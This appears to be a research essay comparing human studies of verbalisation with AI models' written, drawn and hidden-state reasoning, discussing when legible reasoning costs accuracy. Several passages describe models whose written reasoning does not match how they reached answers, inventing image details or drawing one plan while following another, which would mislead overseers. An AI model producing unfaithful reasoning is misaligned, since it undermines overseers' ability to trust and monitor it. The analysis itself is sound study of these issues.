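In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the distinction by combining 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. On a task that half of people pass, that would be a loss of about 3 percentage points. The result held after they allowed for whether a task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently. All the methods tended to slow people down.

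An average effect near zero could still include losses on a few kinds of task, and few of the best-known insight experiments used pure thinking aloud. The 1993 instruction came close, but it included saying "anything you read", which may have led people back to the problem's misleading wording. The benefit from explaining is also an average. In Macchi and colleagues' experiment, performance was 50 points higher on one problem and 44 points lower on the other when people had to explain. Explaining seems to push people towards orderly, defensible steps, which help only if they lead to the answer.

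Rewarding a model for legible reasoning is more like asking a person to explain their thinking than asking them to think aloud, because the model has to write text that someone else can follow, including steps it might otherwise have skipped. This is especially true when the reward depends on whether a weaker reader can follow each step. A reward that only requires the text to stay in one language is closer to asking for a translation, and might mainly slow the model down. On this analogy, legibility rewards should do little harm on step-by-step problems and may even help. The analogy has limits, because a person can keep thinking silently while talking, whereas a model's text is also part of its working memory.

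In 2019, Kiyokawa and Dienes tested whether writing for a reader hurts problem solving more than writing for oneself, using a puzzle in which people arrange four pieces into a T. After five minutes, participants wrote notes to themselves, instructions for someone else, or something about their hobbies. Three of 11 solved the puzzle after writing to themselves, 5 of 12 after writing to others, and 8 of 11 after writing about hobbies. Writing about the puzzle probably made people less likely to solve it, but the groups were far too small to show whether the audience mattered.

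### Learning hidden rules

People can also learn patterns that they struggle to state. Arthur Reber studied this with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of letters. One grammar allows strings that begin with T, repeat S any number of times and end with XS, such as TSXS and TSSSXS, but not TPXS. It also allows strings with other patterns, such as PTVPS. After memorising some examples, people can sort new strings into allowed and forbidden ones better than chance, but they explain the rules poorly. Reber reported in 1976 that people learned better when nobody had told them to look for rules.

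That could mean that looking for rules distracts people from memorising. Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*, ruled this out by asking for the rules only after people had memorised 15 strings. Ten participants then spent four minutes writing down the rules they had learned, while 11 wrote down the rules of a sport. Both groups then sorted 88 cards, half with allowed strings and half with forbidden ones.

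Those who had written about the strings sorted an average of 47.7 cards correctly, compared with 56.1 for the others. Guessing would give 44, so the first group beat chance by 3.7 cards and the second by 12.1. Most of the learning no longer showed in the group that had written. The effect is large, but the sample was tiny, and Fallshore and Schooler described their evidence as preliminary.

People may have been able to put this knowledge into words. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) argue in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* that people may sort the strings using conscious knowledge of letter pairs. Someone who has noticed that P never follows T can reject TPXS without any sense of the whole grammar. If so, asking people for "rules" may hurt their performance because it makes them invent general rules when a list of familiar pairs would have served them better. Asking for familiar pairs instead might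 remove much of the loss.

### Exceptions and choices with many features

Explaining can also mislead people when a rule has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had people learn to sort items into two categories. When a broad pattern fitted most items but not all, prompting people to explain the categories made them learn more slowly and overgeneralise the pattern.

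Suppose that eight of ten cars follow a colour rule and the other two break it. The quickest way to classify all ten correctly is to learn the rule and memorise the two exceptions, or to memorise all ten. A person who has to explain why each car belongs in its group will keep looking for one reason that covers them all. The information is easy to put into words, unlike a face or a layout: "the red one with the dented door is in group B." The difficulty arises because people expect a good explanation to cover every case, so someone who only had to say their thoughts aloud might avoid it.

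Judgements that combine many features may suffer in a similar way. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which people tasted and rated strawberry jams. Their ratings agreed quite well with those of experts from *Consumer Reports*. When people first had to write down reasons for their preferences, their ratings closely followed those reasons and no longer agreed as well with the experts'. They seem to have judged the jams by whatever was easiest to mention, much as the intermediate wine drinkers may have done.

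Ap Dijksterhuis made the broader claim in 2004 that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought at weighing many features at once. In his experiment, people read about four apartments with a dozen features each. Those who then spent three minutes on a distracting task made better judgments about the apartments than those who spent the time thinking carefully.

That claim has not held up well. In *On making the right choice* (2015), Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 399 people, under conditions that should have favoured the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. When they combined the earlier studies, they found the advantage only in the small ones. Even if the advantage were real, it would be little evidence that using words does harm, because the people who deliberated did so silently and were not asked to write or explain anything. A large number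 of features is therefore a weak reason on its own to expect verbal reasoning to hurt performance.

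## Do models lose on the same tasks as people?

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six psychology experiments in which thinking, talking or explaining had made people do worse. They tested whether AI models also did worse when they reasoned in writing first instead of answering at once. Nearly all the models did worse after reasoning on three of the tests, and the results on the other three were mixed.

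GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took all six:

| Test | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string fits a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Matching faces | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning categories with exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spotting a contradiction | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Tilting glasses | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best apartment | 61% | 63% |

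For the categories, fewer passes are better. The contradiction scores come from the largest of three question sets, and the apartment scores are averages over three levels of difficulty.

### The three losses

For the grammar test, Liu and colleagues generated 100 artificial grammars similar to the one Fallshore and Schooler had used with people. A model saw 15 allowed strings and then judged whether 44 new ones were allowed. Half of the new strings had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%. Eight models took the test both with and without reasoning, and seven of them did worse with it. Claude 3 Opus, for example, fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rose from 65.9% to 67.7%.

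The paper's largest drop, 36.3 percentage points, is between two different models. On a sample of 440 questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered at once, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7%. The models also differ in their training, but GPT-4o itself scored only 62.5% when it reasoned first, on what appears to be the same sample, so most of the gap probably comes from reasoning.

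In one example, GPT-4o wrote that all the strings had seven letters, although several were shorter, and then rejected an allowed string because it had six. It had invented a general rule instead of relying on familiar letter pairs, as people may also do on this task. Telling GPT-4o to look for letter pairs raised its accuracy with reasoning to only 68.4%, which suggests that inventing rules was not the whole problem.

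In the face test, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description of age, gender, race, eyes and hair. All six models did worse after reasoning, although one drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94.8%, which more than doubled its errors. But its accuracy was still so high that reasoning in words can't have held it back much.

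One follow-up test doesn't fit the idea that faces are hard to put into words. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 problems in which the candidates had different descriptions, so words could help tell them apart. The loss from reasoning in words should have shrunk, but it was bigger than before, with accuracy falling from 61% to 32%. The model could also see every picture while it reasoned, whereas people in the original experiment had to remember the robber. GPT-4o may simply have been bad at comparing pictures step by step.

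In the categories test, models sorted ten vehicles into two classes, going through the list up to 15 times with feedback after each answer. A broad pattern, such as being suited to a cold climate, gave the right class for about eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate. The model could still see its earlier answers and the feedback, so after one pass it only had to look up the plate. GPT-4o learned the whole list in about three passes when it answered immediately. With reasoning, it levelled off at about eight out of ten, the score the broad pattern alone would give. In the original human experiment, people who had to explain the categories made the same mistake.

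This loss disappeared when the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check whether it had seen the same one before. In all 15 trials, it then classified every vehicle correctly on the second pass, with or without reasoning. Words could express all the necessary information, but the model had been using them badly. Forcing the reasoning into words therefore does almost no harm on this task, and a developer can avoid the loss by changing the prompt without giving up readable text.

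### A loss requires a skill to lose

The glass-tilting test used pictures of two glasses, one with water in it. Models chose which of four marks the second glass should be filled to so that both would spill at the same angle. Five models scored 35% to 42% when they answered immediately and 31% to 40% after reasoning. None of the differences was statistically significant.

People do better on this problem when they imagine tilting the glasses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models lacked this ability, so reasoning in words couldn't interfere with it. Similarly, the novices in the wine experiment had little tasting skill for a description to disrupt. The grammar results also fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5% without reasoning, barely better than guessing, and lost only 2 points when it reasoned. GPT-4o had by far the best score without reasoning and lost 23 points.

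A test that shows no loss now may therefore show one later, once models acquire a non-verbal skill that words can disrupt. But better models might also make better use of words. For example, a model that could measure the picture accurately could calculate the spilling angles in writing and get every question right.

Some models have visual knowledge that they can't express in text. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models to draw portraits of fictional people from their names. The models drew the right eye colour, hair and accessories, but when asked to describe the same people in words, they usually did little better than guessing. A limited vocabulary can't explain this, because brown eyes are easy to describe. A model restricted to text could lose a great deal on tasks that depend on such visual knowledge.

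Reasoning in words had a clearer advantage on the other two tests. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird had found that people became worse at noticing a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. GPT-4o instead improved by about 40 points when it reasoned, perhaps because its training data contained so much formal logic. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without reasoning, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% when it reasoned.

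In the apartment test, each of four apartments had 80 features, and the best was the one with the highest total rating. Written reasoning suits this task because a model can list the features and add up their value. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices. It's not clear from this result that models differ from people, because the claim that people choose better without deliberating has failed to replicate.

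### How well human experiments predict losses

Before these tests, the meta-analysis *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) had found that most of the gains from written reasoning were in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. In some other areas, such as classifying text, it could reduce accuracy.

Liu and colleagues used 378 comparisons from that meta-analysis to check whether the human experiments had led them to unusually bad cases. Their six tasks had produced 50 comparisons, so they drew 50 at random from the 378 and repeated this 100,000 times. None of the draws had a larger average loss than their own results. This suggests psychology experiments are a useful guide to where models might lose. But the test overstates how certain we can be, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and often from the same models, so they are not independent.

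Newer models still show some of the pattern that Sprague and colleagues found. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions but by only 0.2 points on reading comprehension. However, on a smaller test the model got 96% of the comprehension questions right without reasoning, so it had little room to improve.

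### Tests on newer models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and limited their written reasoning to 1,000 tokens. Developers have since trained models to reason at much greater length. Many of these models have a "thinking" mode that users can turn off, so the same model can be tested with and without it. This is a fairer comparison than the one between o1-preview and GPT-4o.

The closest follow-ups involve finding hidden patterns. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models a few examples of a rule and asked them to apply it to a new case. Across nine datasets, accuracy was 5.1 points higher on average when the models answered without first reasoning in words.

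Part of the harm came from the distance between the examples and the answer, regardless of what the text in between was about. When the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. When they instead placed a model's own reasoning before the examples, accuracy recovered substantially. But on two datasets real reasoning did more harm than filler, probably because the models often worked out the wrong rule.

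Models sometimes gave the right answer after stating a wrong rule. On a dataset that uses a small invented language, they both stated the right rule and applied it in only 5.3% of cases, but they gave the right answer in 16.7% of cases when they reasoned. Some of the correct answers must have come from something other than the written rule, so an overseer who read the reasoning would be misled about how the model reached them.

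Zheng and colleagues also tested three early reasoning models on three of the datasets. DeepSeek-R1 got 26.8% right, while DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model, got 26.5% by answering immediately. R1 used about 13 times as many tokens, with the tokens a model writes weighted more heavily than those it reads. Saving those tokens would therefore be a reason to drop readable reasoning, even though R1 was no less accurate.

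Two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models gave opposite results on another pattern-learning task in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). Turning thinking off often greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions of the next item in a sequence, especially when the hidden structure was a line. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did worse when the researchers limited its thinking to 128 tokens, the lowest setting available. Pro, the stronger model, may have made better use of its reasoning, but the tests also differed because Pro could still reason briefly and Flash could not.

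Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general. They asked models to match names such as Ben and Julia with words about careers and families. A score of 1 meant a model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 meant no bias. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score over 15 stereotypes from 0.59 to 0.18, but had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no similar reduction. If reasoning generally blocked associations learned from statistics, it should have weakened these too. Perhaps the models whose scores fell had learned to avoid stereotypes in safety training, and applied this when they could reason first.

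Models sometimes lose on tasks that are easy to put into words. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B was worse at testing for palindromes when it used thinking, though anyone can do this letter by letter. *BrainBench* (2026) found that thinking helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some trick questions and some questions about everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on tasks about what other people believe, models failed more often when they reasoned longer, and limiting the length of their reasoning helped. The benefit from a limit suggests that length caused some of the failures, although a hard question can also cause both long reasoning and failure. Developers could fix problems like these by teaching models when to stop.

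Losses are also hard to predict from a task's general label. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models did worse than ordinary ones on LogiQA2, and explained this by calling the benchmark a pattern-matching task. But LogiQA2 consists of logic questions, the kind on which Claude Opus 4 gained most in the law school test.

Even comparisons within one model may make reasoning look better than it is. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that thinking reduced accuracy in Qwen3 models. But without thinking, these models did worse on numerical questions than the previous generation, so training them to use both modes may have made their direct answers less accurate.

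### Insight problems and memory

Classic insight problems are a poor test of models because their solutions are widely available online. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles so that the obvious answer became correct. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and Friday is just a day of the week.

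Without thinking, nine models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered versions, while people solved 50.5% and 80.5%. Given the first 40% of an original riddle, some models could reproduce much of the rest almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. High scores on familiar riddles may therefore reflect memory more than an ability to see a problem differently.

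Reasoning seems to help models notice when a familiar solution doesn't apply. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) used 149 puzzles meant to catch models that rely on memory, and thinking raised the accuracy of three models by 30.2, 10.1 and 8.0 points. Thinking also hurt on some puzzles. The model that improved least solved 37 puzzles only with thinking and 25 only without it.

### Insight problems with and without reasoning

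Researchers often study insight with remote associations, in which people have to find a hidden link between words. The daily New York Times puzzle Connections is similar. Players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models on 31 recent puzzles. GPT-5 solved 8.1% with minimal reasoning and 94.4% with a lot of it. That gap exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because the older GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, solved 50.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved with thinking, from 34.7% to 53.2%.

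Two Qwen models did worse with thinking. One solved 50.8% with thinking, while a separately trained version without a thinking mode solved 70.2%. The second pair showed a larger gap, but the thinking model may have run out of space before finishing some answers. The results don't show that Qwen models solve these puzzles better without words, since on other word puzzles in the same study, many models without thinking wrote very long reasoning in the answer itself.

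The benefit on Connections is consistent with Gilhooly and colleagues' experiment, in which talking barely affected people's scores on verbal insight problems. A model can also list possible groups in text and check them against the remaining words. The tests that compare models with and without reasoning are mostly verbal, so we can learn little from them about spatial insight problems, where talking seems to hurt people more.

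*The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 120 Japanese children's riddles that depend on puns, hidden instructions or taking written characters apart. Reasoning models averaged 17.6%, other models 7.6% and people 52.9%. GPT-5 scored within the range of uncertainty around the human average. The reasoning and non-reasoning groups contained different models, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference between them.

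The researchers also searched the written reasoning of four models for correct answers that the models had abandoned. They found such answers in 39% of the questions that Grok 4 got wrong. If Grok 4 had kept them, its score by this count would have risen from 37% to 62%. That is an upper limit, because a model that lists many candidates will sometimes include the right one without good reason to prefer it. Grok 4 often wrote down the right idea but did not identify it as correct, which differs from the usual account of human insight, in which talking stops the right idea from coming to mind.

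Models can also do worse when a puzzle uses pictures instead of words. In *CREATE*, Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026) showed models three images and asked what linked them. For example, a grasshopper, a motorcycle sidecar and a screwdriver all share their names with cocktails. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5% of 80 puzzles, more than the human average of 22.8%. When the researchers gave it the three words instead of the images, it solved 90%.

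Telling the models to name the images first raised Claude Opus 5.5's score to 43.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 7.5% to 28.8%. Of the other nine models, six did worse and one improved. In the 146 attempts where a model named the images correctly, it found the link 26% of the time, compared with 53% when models received the same words without the images. The images seem to have interfered with connecting the words, which is roughly the reverse of verbal overshadowing.

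Rebuses, which represent a phrase through pictures and the arrangement of letters, have so far provided little evidence about whether reasoning in words hurts models. The models in *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (2026) all solved fewer than 10%, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Without a comparison between answering immediately and reasoning first, we can't tell whether the reasoning caused the low scores.

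### Original constructions in mathematics

Recent AI proofs are much stronger evidence that models can find new ways of looking at a problem. One example, discussed in computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), is the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof introduced a completely new construction, according to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, so the model could not have recalled it from its training data.

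The proof does not show whether readable reasoning helped or hindered the model. OpenAI has published little about how the model reasoned, and a finished proof doesn't include the failed attempts or what changed before the successful one. The model could also have made up for a loss by trying more often. If reasoning in words halved the chance of finding a construction from 2% to 1% per attempt, a model making 500 independent attempts would still have a better than 99% chance of finding it at least once. It would need more computation, though, because finding the construction would take about twice as many attempts on average.

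## Spatial and visual problems when models must reason in text

Many models can take images as input but can reason only in text. Some of the losses in the previous section, such as GPT-4o's on matching faces, came from these models. Newer models can also draw partway through their reasoning, so researchers can give one model the same problem and change only the medium it reasons in.

### What a description leaves out

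"The cup is to the left of the plate" is true of thousands of arrangements. Coordinates can give an exact position, but the model has to estimate them from the image. Shapes take even more text to describe exactly. An irregular outline might need fifty points, while a word like "kidney-shaped" gives only a rough category.

Continuous quantities lose precision when a model rounds them to write them down. Suppose a ball bounces around a square box with several holes, and the model's estimate of its direction is one degree out. After the ball travels ten box widths, its predicted position is off by about 17% of the box's width, which could be enough for the model to pick the wrong hole.

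The number of relations between objects also grows quickly. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. A list of coordinates implies the spatial relation between every pair, but the model has to calculate each one it needs.

How much this matters depends on the task. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, prove a limit on how much it can help to keep a record of a changing scene. Let $s$ be the true states of the scene so far, $o$ the model's record of them in words or pictures, $r$ the next reasoning step and $h$ the steps before it. Under their assumptions,

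$\text{gain} \le \min\{\, I(o; s),\; I(r; s, h) \,\}$

The gain is how much the record reduces uncertainty about the next step, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A vague record makes the first term small. If the next step depends on very little, the second term is small, and a more detailed record can't help much and may even do harm by giving the model more to get wrong.

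### A frozen lake in text and in pictures

FrozenLake is a puzzle in which a character crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. A 6 by 6 grid might have eight holes, with the start and goal in opposite corners. Listing those ten positions as coordinates like "(2,5)" takes about 60 tokens, while typing out the grid with one symbol per square takes about 42, including line breaks. If the holes leave a direct route open, the character needs ten moves, and writing each move with the new position might take another 60 tokens.

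If the model draws the lake after every move, it divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and uses one token per patch. Ten pictures then take 2,560 tokens, more than 20 times as many as the text.

Text can also easily hold the information. Each of the 36 squares is ice, a hole, the start or the goal, so the layout contains at most 72 bits, which five tokens could carry in theory. The risk is in copying the picture into text. If the model misreads one square in 120, it will get all 36 right only about 74% of the time. On a 20-by-20 lake, the same error rate would leave fewer than 4% of layouts correct.

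Real models often misread layouts. In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their models' written layouts did not match the picture 25.7% of the time when written as coordinates and 22.3% of the time when written as grids. Some of the lakes were as small as 3 by 3, so the models must have misread more than one square in 120.

Writing the layout down still helped. A version of Qwen 2.5-VL trained to give its moves directly found a shortest safe route on 68.6% of lakes. The figure was 74.4% when the model wrote coordinates first and 73.1% when it typed the grid. The 74.4% almost equals the share of layouts it copied correctly into coordinates. That may be a coincidence, but it would fit if nearly all the remaining failures came from misreading the picture.

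Xu and colleagues also trained a model that had seen only images and video to plan by drawing each successive state. It averaged 80.6% across FrozenLake, mazes and a task about moving a printer, while the text model averaged 53.6%. The 27-point gap overstates how much reasoning in words hurts performance, because the two systems started from different models and only the picture model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A version of the picture model that learned by copying correct solutions, as the text model had, scored 56.1%, only 2.5 points above the text model. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on the text model, but its FrozenLake score fell to between 54% and 60%. Either pictures made learning from rewards easier on this task, or the training recipe suited the picture model better.

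### Letting the same model draw

Early systems used pictures mainly to support written reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe two examples. In Visual Sketchpad, a model calls drawing tools, and in Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, it draws the result of each step. In both systems, the model still uses text to choose the next step.

Wu and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison so far. They trained BAGEL, an open model that can write and draw, to reason in up to three ways on each of seven tasks. In the first, it reasoned in text without stating where everything was. In the second, it also wrote out the state of the scene as coordinates or a grid of symbols. In the third, it drew the scene between passages of text.

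| Task | What the model has to work out | Did drawing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Where the holes are after unfolding a punched sheet | Yes |
| Moving objects | A scene after several additions, removals and colour changes | Yes |
| Ball tracking | Which hole a bouncing ball enters | Yes |
| Cube stacks | How a stack looks from an unseen side | Yes |
| Photographs of rooms | Where cameras, objects and areas are in relation to each other | Only on some questions |
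| Maze | A route through a small grid | No |
| Sokoban | How to push a box to its target | No |

Text is enough for mazes and Sokoban because the model only has to track one or two positions. On paper folding, a model that reasoned by drawing needed less than a quarter as many training examples to reach the same accuracy as one that used written descriptions.

The cube task shows most clearly what goes wrong in text. A stack's outline from the back is the mirror image of its outline from the front. If # marks a cube and a dot marks an empty space, the three rows "#..", "##." and "###" become "..#", ".##" and "###". The nine symbols record the outline completely, and reversing each row is easy. Roughly half of the questions required only this kind of mirroring. Yet the outlines BAGEL wrote in symbols were almost never right on the larger stacks, while the ones it drew scored above 50% at every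 size.

Here the text could hold all the information, so the model must have been bad at rotating objects represented as symbols. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had seen many objects rotate in videos but had little practice with grids of letters. If so, more training on such grids might reduce the loss. When they trained the model on three of the tasks with reinforcement learning, both formats improved but the gap between them remained.

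They also checked whether learning to draw had damaged BAGEL's writing. This is unlikely, because a model that shared its underlying language model but could not draw did about as well in text. Drawing's advantage could still come from the extra computation it takes, which the researchers did not equalise, or from training on correct intermediate pictures that the other versions never saw. The tests on ball tracking and moving objects also did not include a version that wrote coordinates, because models are bad at reading them off a picture without tools. A model that could measure positions with a program might not need to draw.

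Two other studies help separate the benefit of training on pictures from the benefit of drawing them. In *APIVOT* (2026), a model trained on both text and images beat one trained only on text by 3.8 points at planning tasks, even when neither could use images while reasoning. Letting it draw during the test produced a larger gain, and giving it correct pictures improved its score further. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) found that drawing an intermediate picture helped models combine two views of a scene. After training that made the model rely more on its drawing, hiding the drawing did the most harm on questions that can be answered by lining up the two views. This suggests that the content of the drawing helped, not just the extra computation used to make it.

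Experiments that give models ready-made drawings show how much good drawings could help. In *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote 546 problems and made helpful intermediate pictures for each by hand. Fifteen commercial models averaged 13.3% whether they answered directly or reasoned in text, and 18.0% when they received the pictures. The pictures raised the average on physics problems from about 21% to 40%, but added only one percentage point on puzzles.

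Part of this gain comes from work people did when making the pictures. One problem asks how many red dots lie where two shapes overlap, and the supplied picture has both outlines drawn in, which is much of the work of solving it. Detailed written instructions for each type of task added only 1.4 points, but they describe how to find the outlines without giving their positions. A fairer test would give the models the coordinates of the shapes' corners.

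*Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) compared the same written reasoning with and without pictures between its steps. A few pictures could help, but as their number grew, removing them gave equal or better results. Switching between text and pictures seems to disrupt the text that follows, and pictures also bring in irrelevant detail. The researchers therefore used intermediate pictures to train a model that then reasoned only in words.

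### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

A model that gets a visual puzzle wrong may have misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. If it misread the picture, changing the medium of its reasoning may not help.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning on puzzles that require working out a rule from a few example pictures. They had a model describe each picture separately, so the description could not give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle with both the pictures and the descriptions. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20% on one set of puzzles and from 62% to 73% on another. They attributed about 80% of the failures they inspected to misperception.

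On a third set, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% of the puzzles alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. The last score is close to the 93% that GPT-4o got by itself. Words helped in all these cases, as they did on the cocktail puzzles, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher when it named the pictures first. But the shapes in these puzzles are fairly easy to describe, and the models still had the pictures, so the result doesn't show that a description could replace the picture.

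Reasoning in words can also lead a model to answers that don't match the image. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 17 models on 13 sets of spatial questions about images. Asking for written reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. It improved slightly on two of the 13 sets, but dropped most on questions about depth and distance, from 83.8% to 76.1%.

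The researchers then replaced every image with a plain grey rectangle and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly and 43% of the time when it reasoned first. Another model, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, wrote that the entrance was at the bottom of the image and gave coordinates. Caves are usually below trees, so such a guess may be right with a real picture, and an overseer reading the reasoning would think the model had looked at it.

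The loss almost vanished in stronger models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% when told to reason and 69.7% when not told to, and GPT-5-mini scored about the same both ways. The instruction may have changed little, since GPT-5 can reason without being told to. Kancheti and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters of reasoning per question, compared with 3,600 for a Qwen model. They suggest that long reasoning gives a model more chances to invent details. If that is right, developers could avoid much of this loss by training models to write less, while still having them reason in text.

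Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, gave models written stories about where things were and compared reasoning in sentences with reasoning on a grid. The grid improved performance by up to 42%. The models had no picture to misread, so this loss came from reasoning about a layout in sentences. Switching to a grid doesn't always help, so they also built a measure to predict when it would.

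### Visual tokens that nobody can read

Drawing a full picture at each step is slow, so some researchers train models to represent pictures in hidden states instead. At certain points the model stops choosing words and feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, usually for a fixed number of steps, before it returns to text. *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) describes a typical way of training this. The first stage trains the hidden states to match a compressed version of a helpful picture. The second drops that requirement, and the model learns to use the states in whatever way leads to the right text.

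These methods have raised scores, but the hidden images may not be the reason. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, examined three such models and found that their hidden tokens looked much the same whatever the picture or question. They then overwrote all the hidden tokens in one model, Monet, with a single fixed set of numbers. Accuracy rose by 0.5% on one benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. When Monet had to answer questions about a picture from its hidden tokens alone, it did worse than models that guessed from the wording of the questions.

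*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar result in four models. For every model and dataset, the researchers could replace the hidden tokens with uninformative ones and keep accuracy within 2 points of the original.

Li and colleagues also rewrote Monet's training data, replacing each intermediate picture with a written description of what had changed, such as a region being enlarged. A model trained on this text beat Monet by 4.0% and 4.9% on two benchmarks of fine visual detail. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) likewise trains a model to describe imagined changes to an image in readable text.

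So far, hidden visual tokens give developers little reason to abandon readable reasoning on these tasks, but this could change quickly. The tokens failed because training did not teach the models to put useful information in them, so the failure is weak evidence about how much they could carry. Most of the tests also involve small details in photographs, which are easier to describe in words than paper folding is.

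A model can also process spatial information internally while writing ordinary text. When Wu and colleagues trained BAGEL on mazes with the coordinates masked out, a simple program could still recover the character's position from the model's hidden states almost perfectly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that training on images changes how a model processes spatial problems that contain only text. Interfering with the internal signals involved showed that the model needed them, but not whether it was forming anything like an image. The text a model writes about a spatial problem may therefore leave out much of its spatial processing.

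### Drawings and code that people can check

Any gain from drawing counts towards the verbalisation cost as a loss from using words. But a developer can let a model draw and still keep its reasoning legible. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes models that produce human-readable images as intermediate steps from those that manipulate visual information internally without decoding it. An overseer may spot a misplaced hole faster in a sketch of a folded sheet than in a paragraph. A typed grid or a short program that calculates a ball's path is also readable, and anyone can rerun the program.

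Software can check some of these records too. To train their picture model, Xu and colleagues wrote a program that compared each drawing with the previous one, identified the move and penalised it if it was illegal. This is easy on a small grid with fixed rules, but it would be much harder for sketches of a real room, where no program has a complete list of permitted changes.

Most benchmarks check only the final answer. *See2Think* (2026) proposes testing three things: whether the model asked for a relevant drawing, whether the drawing shows what the model asked for, and whether the model's later reasoning depends on the drawing. The third test matters most to an overseer who reads the drawings, because a model could draw one plan and follow another, and even a clear drawing would then mislead the overseer.

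### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games played on a screen. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the organisation ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. One possible explanation was that models that think in text cannot handle visual worlds like these.

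By September that no longer held. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

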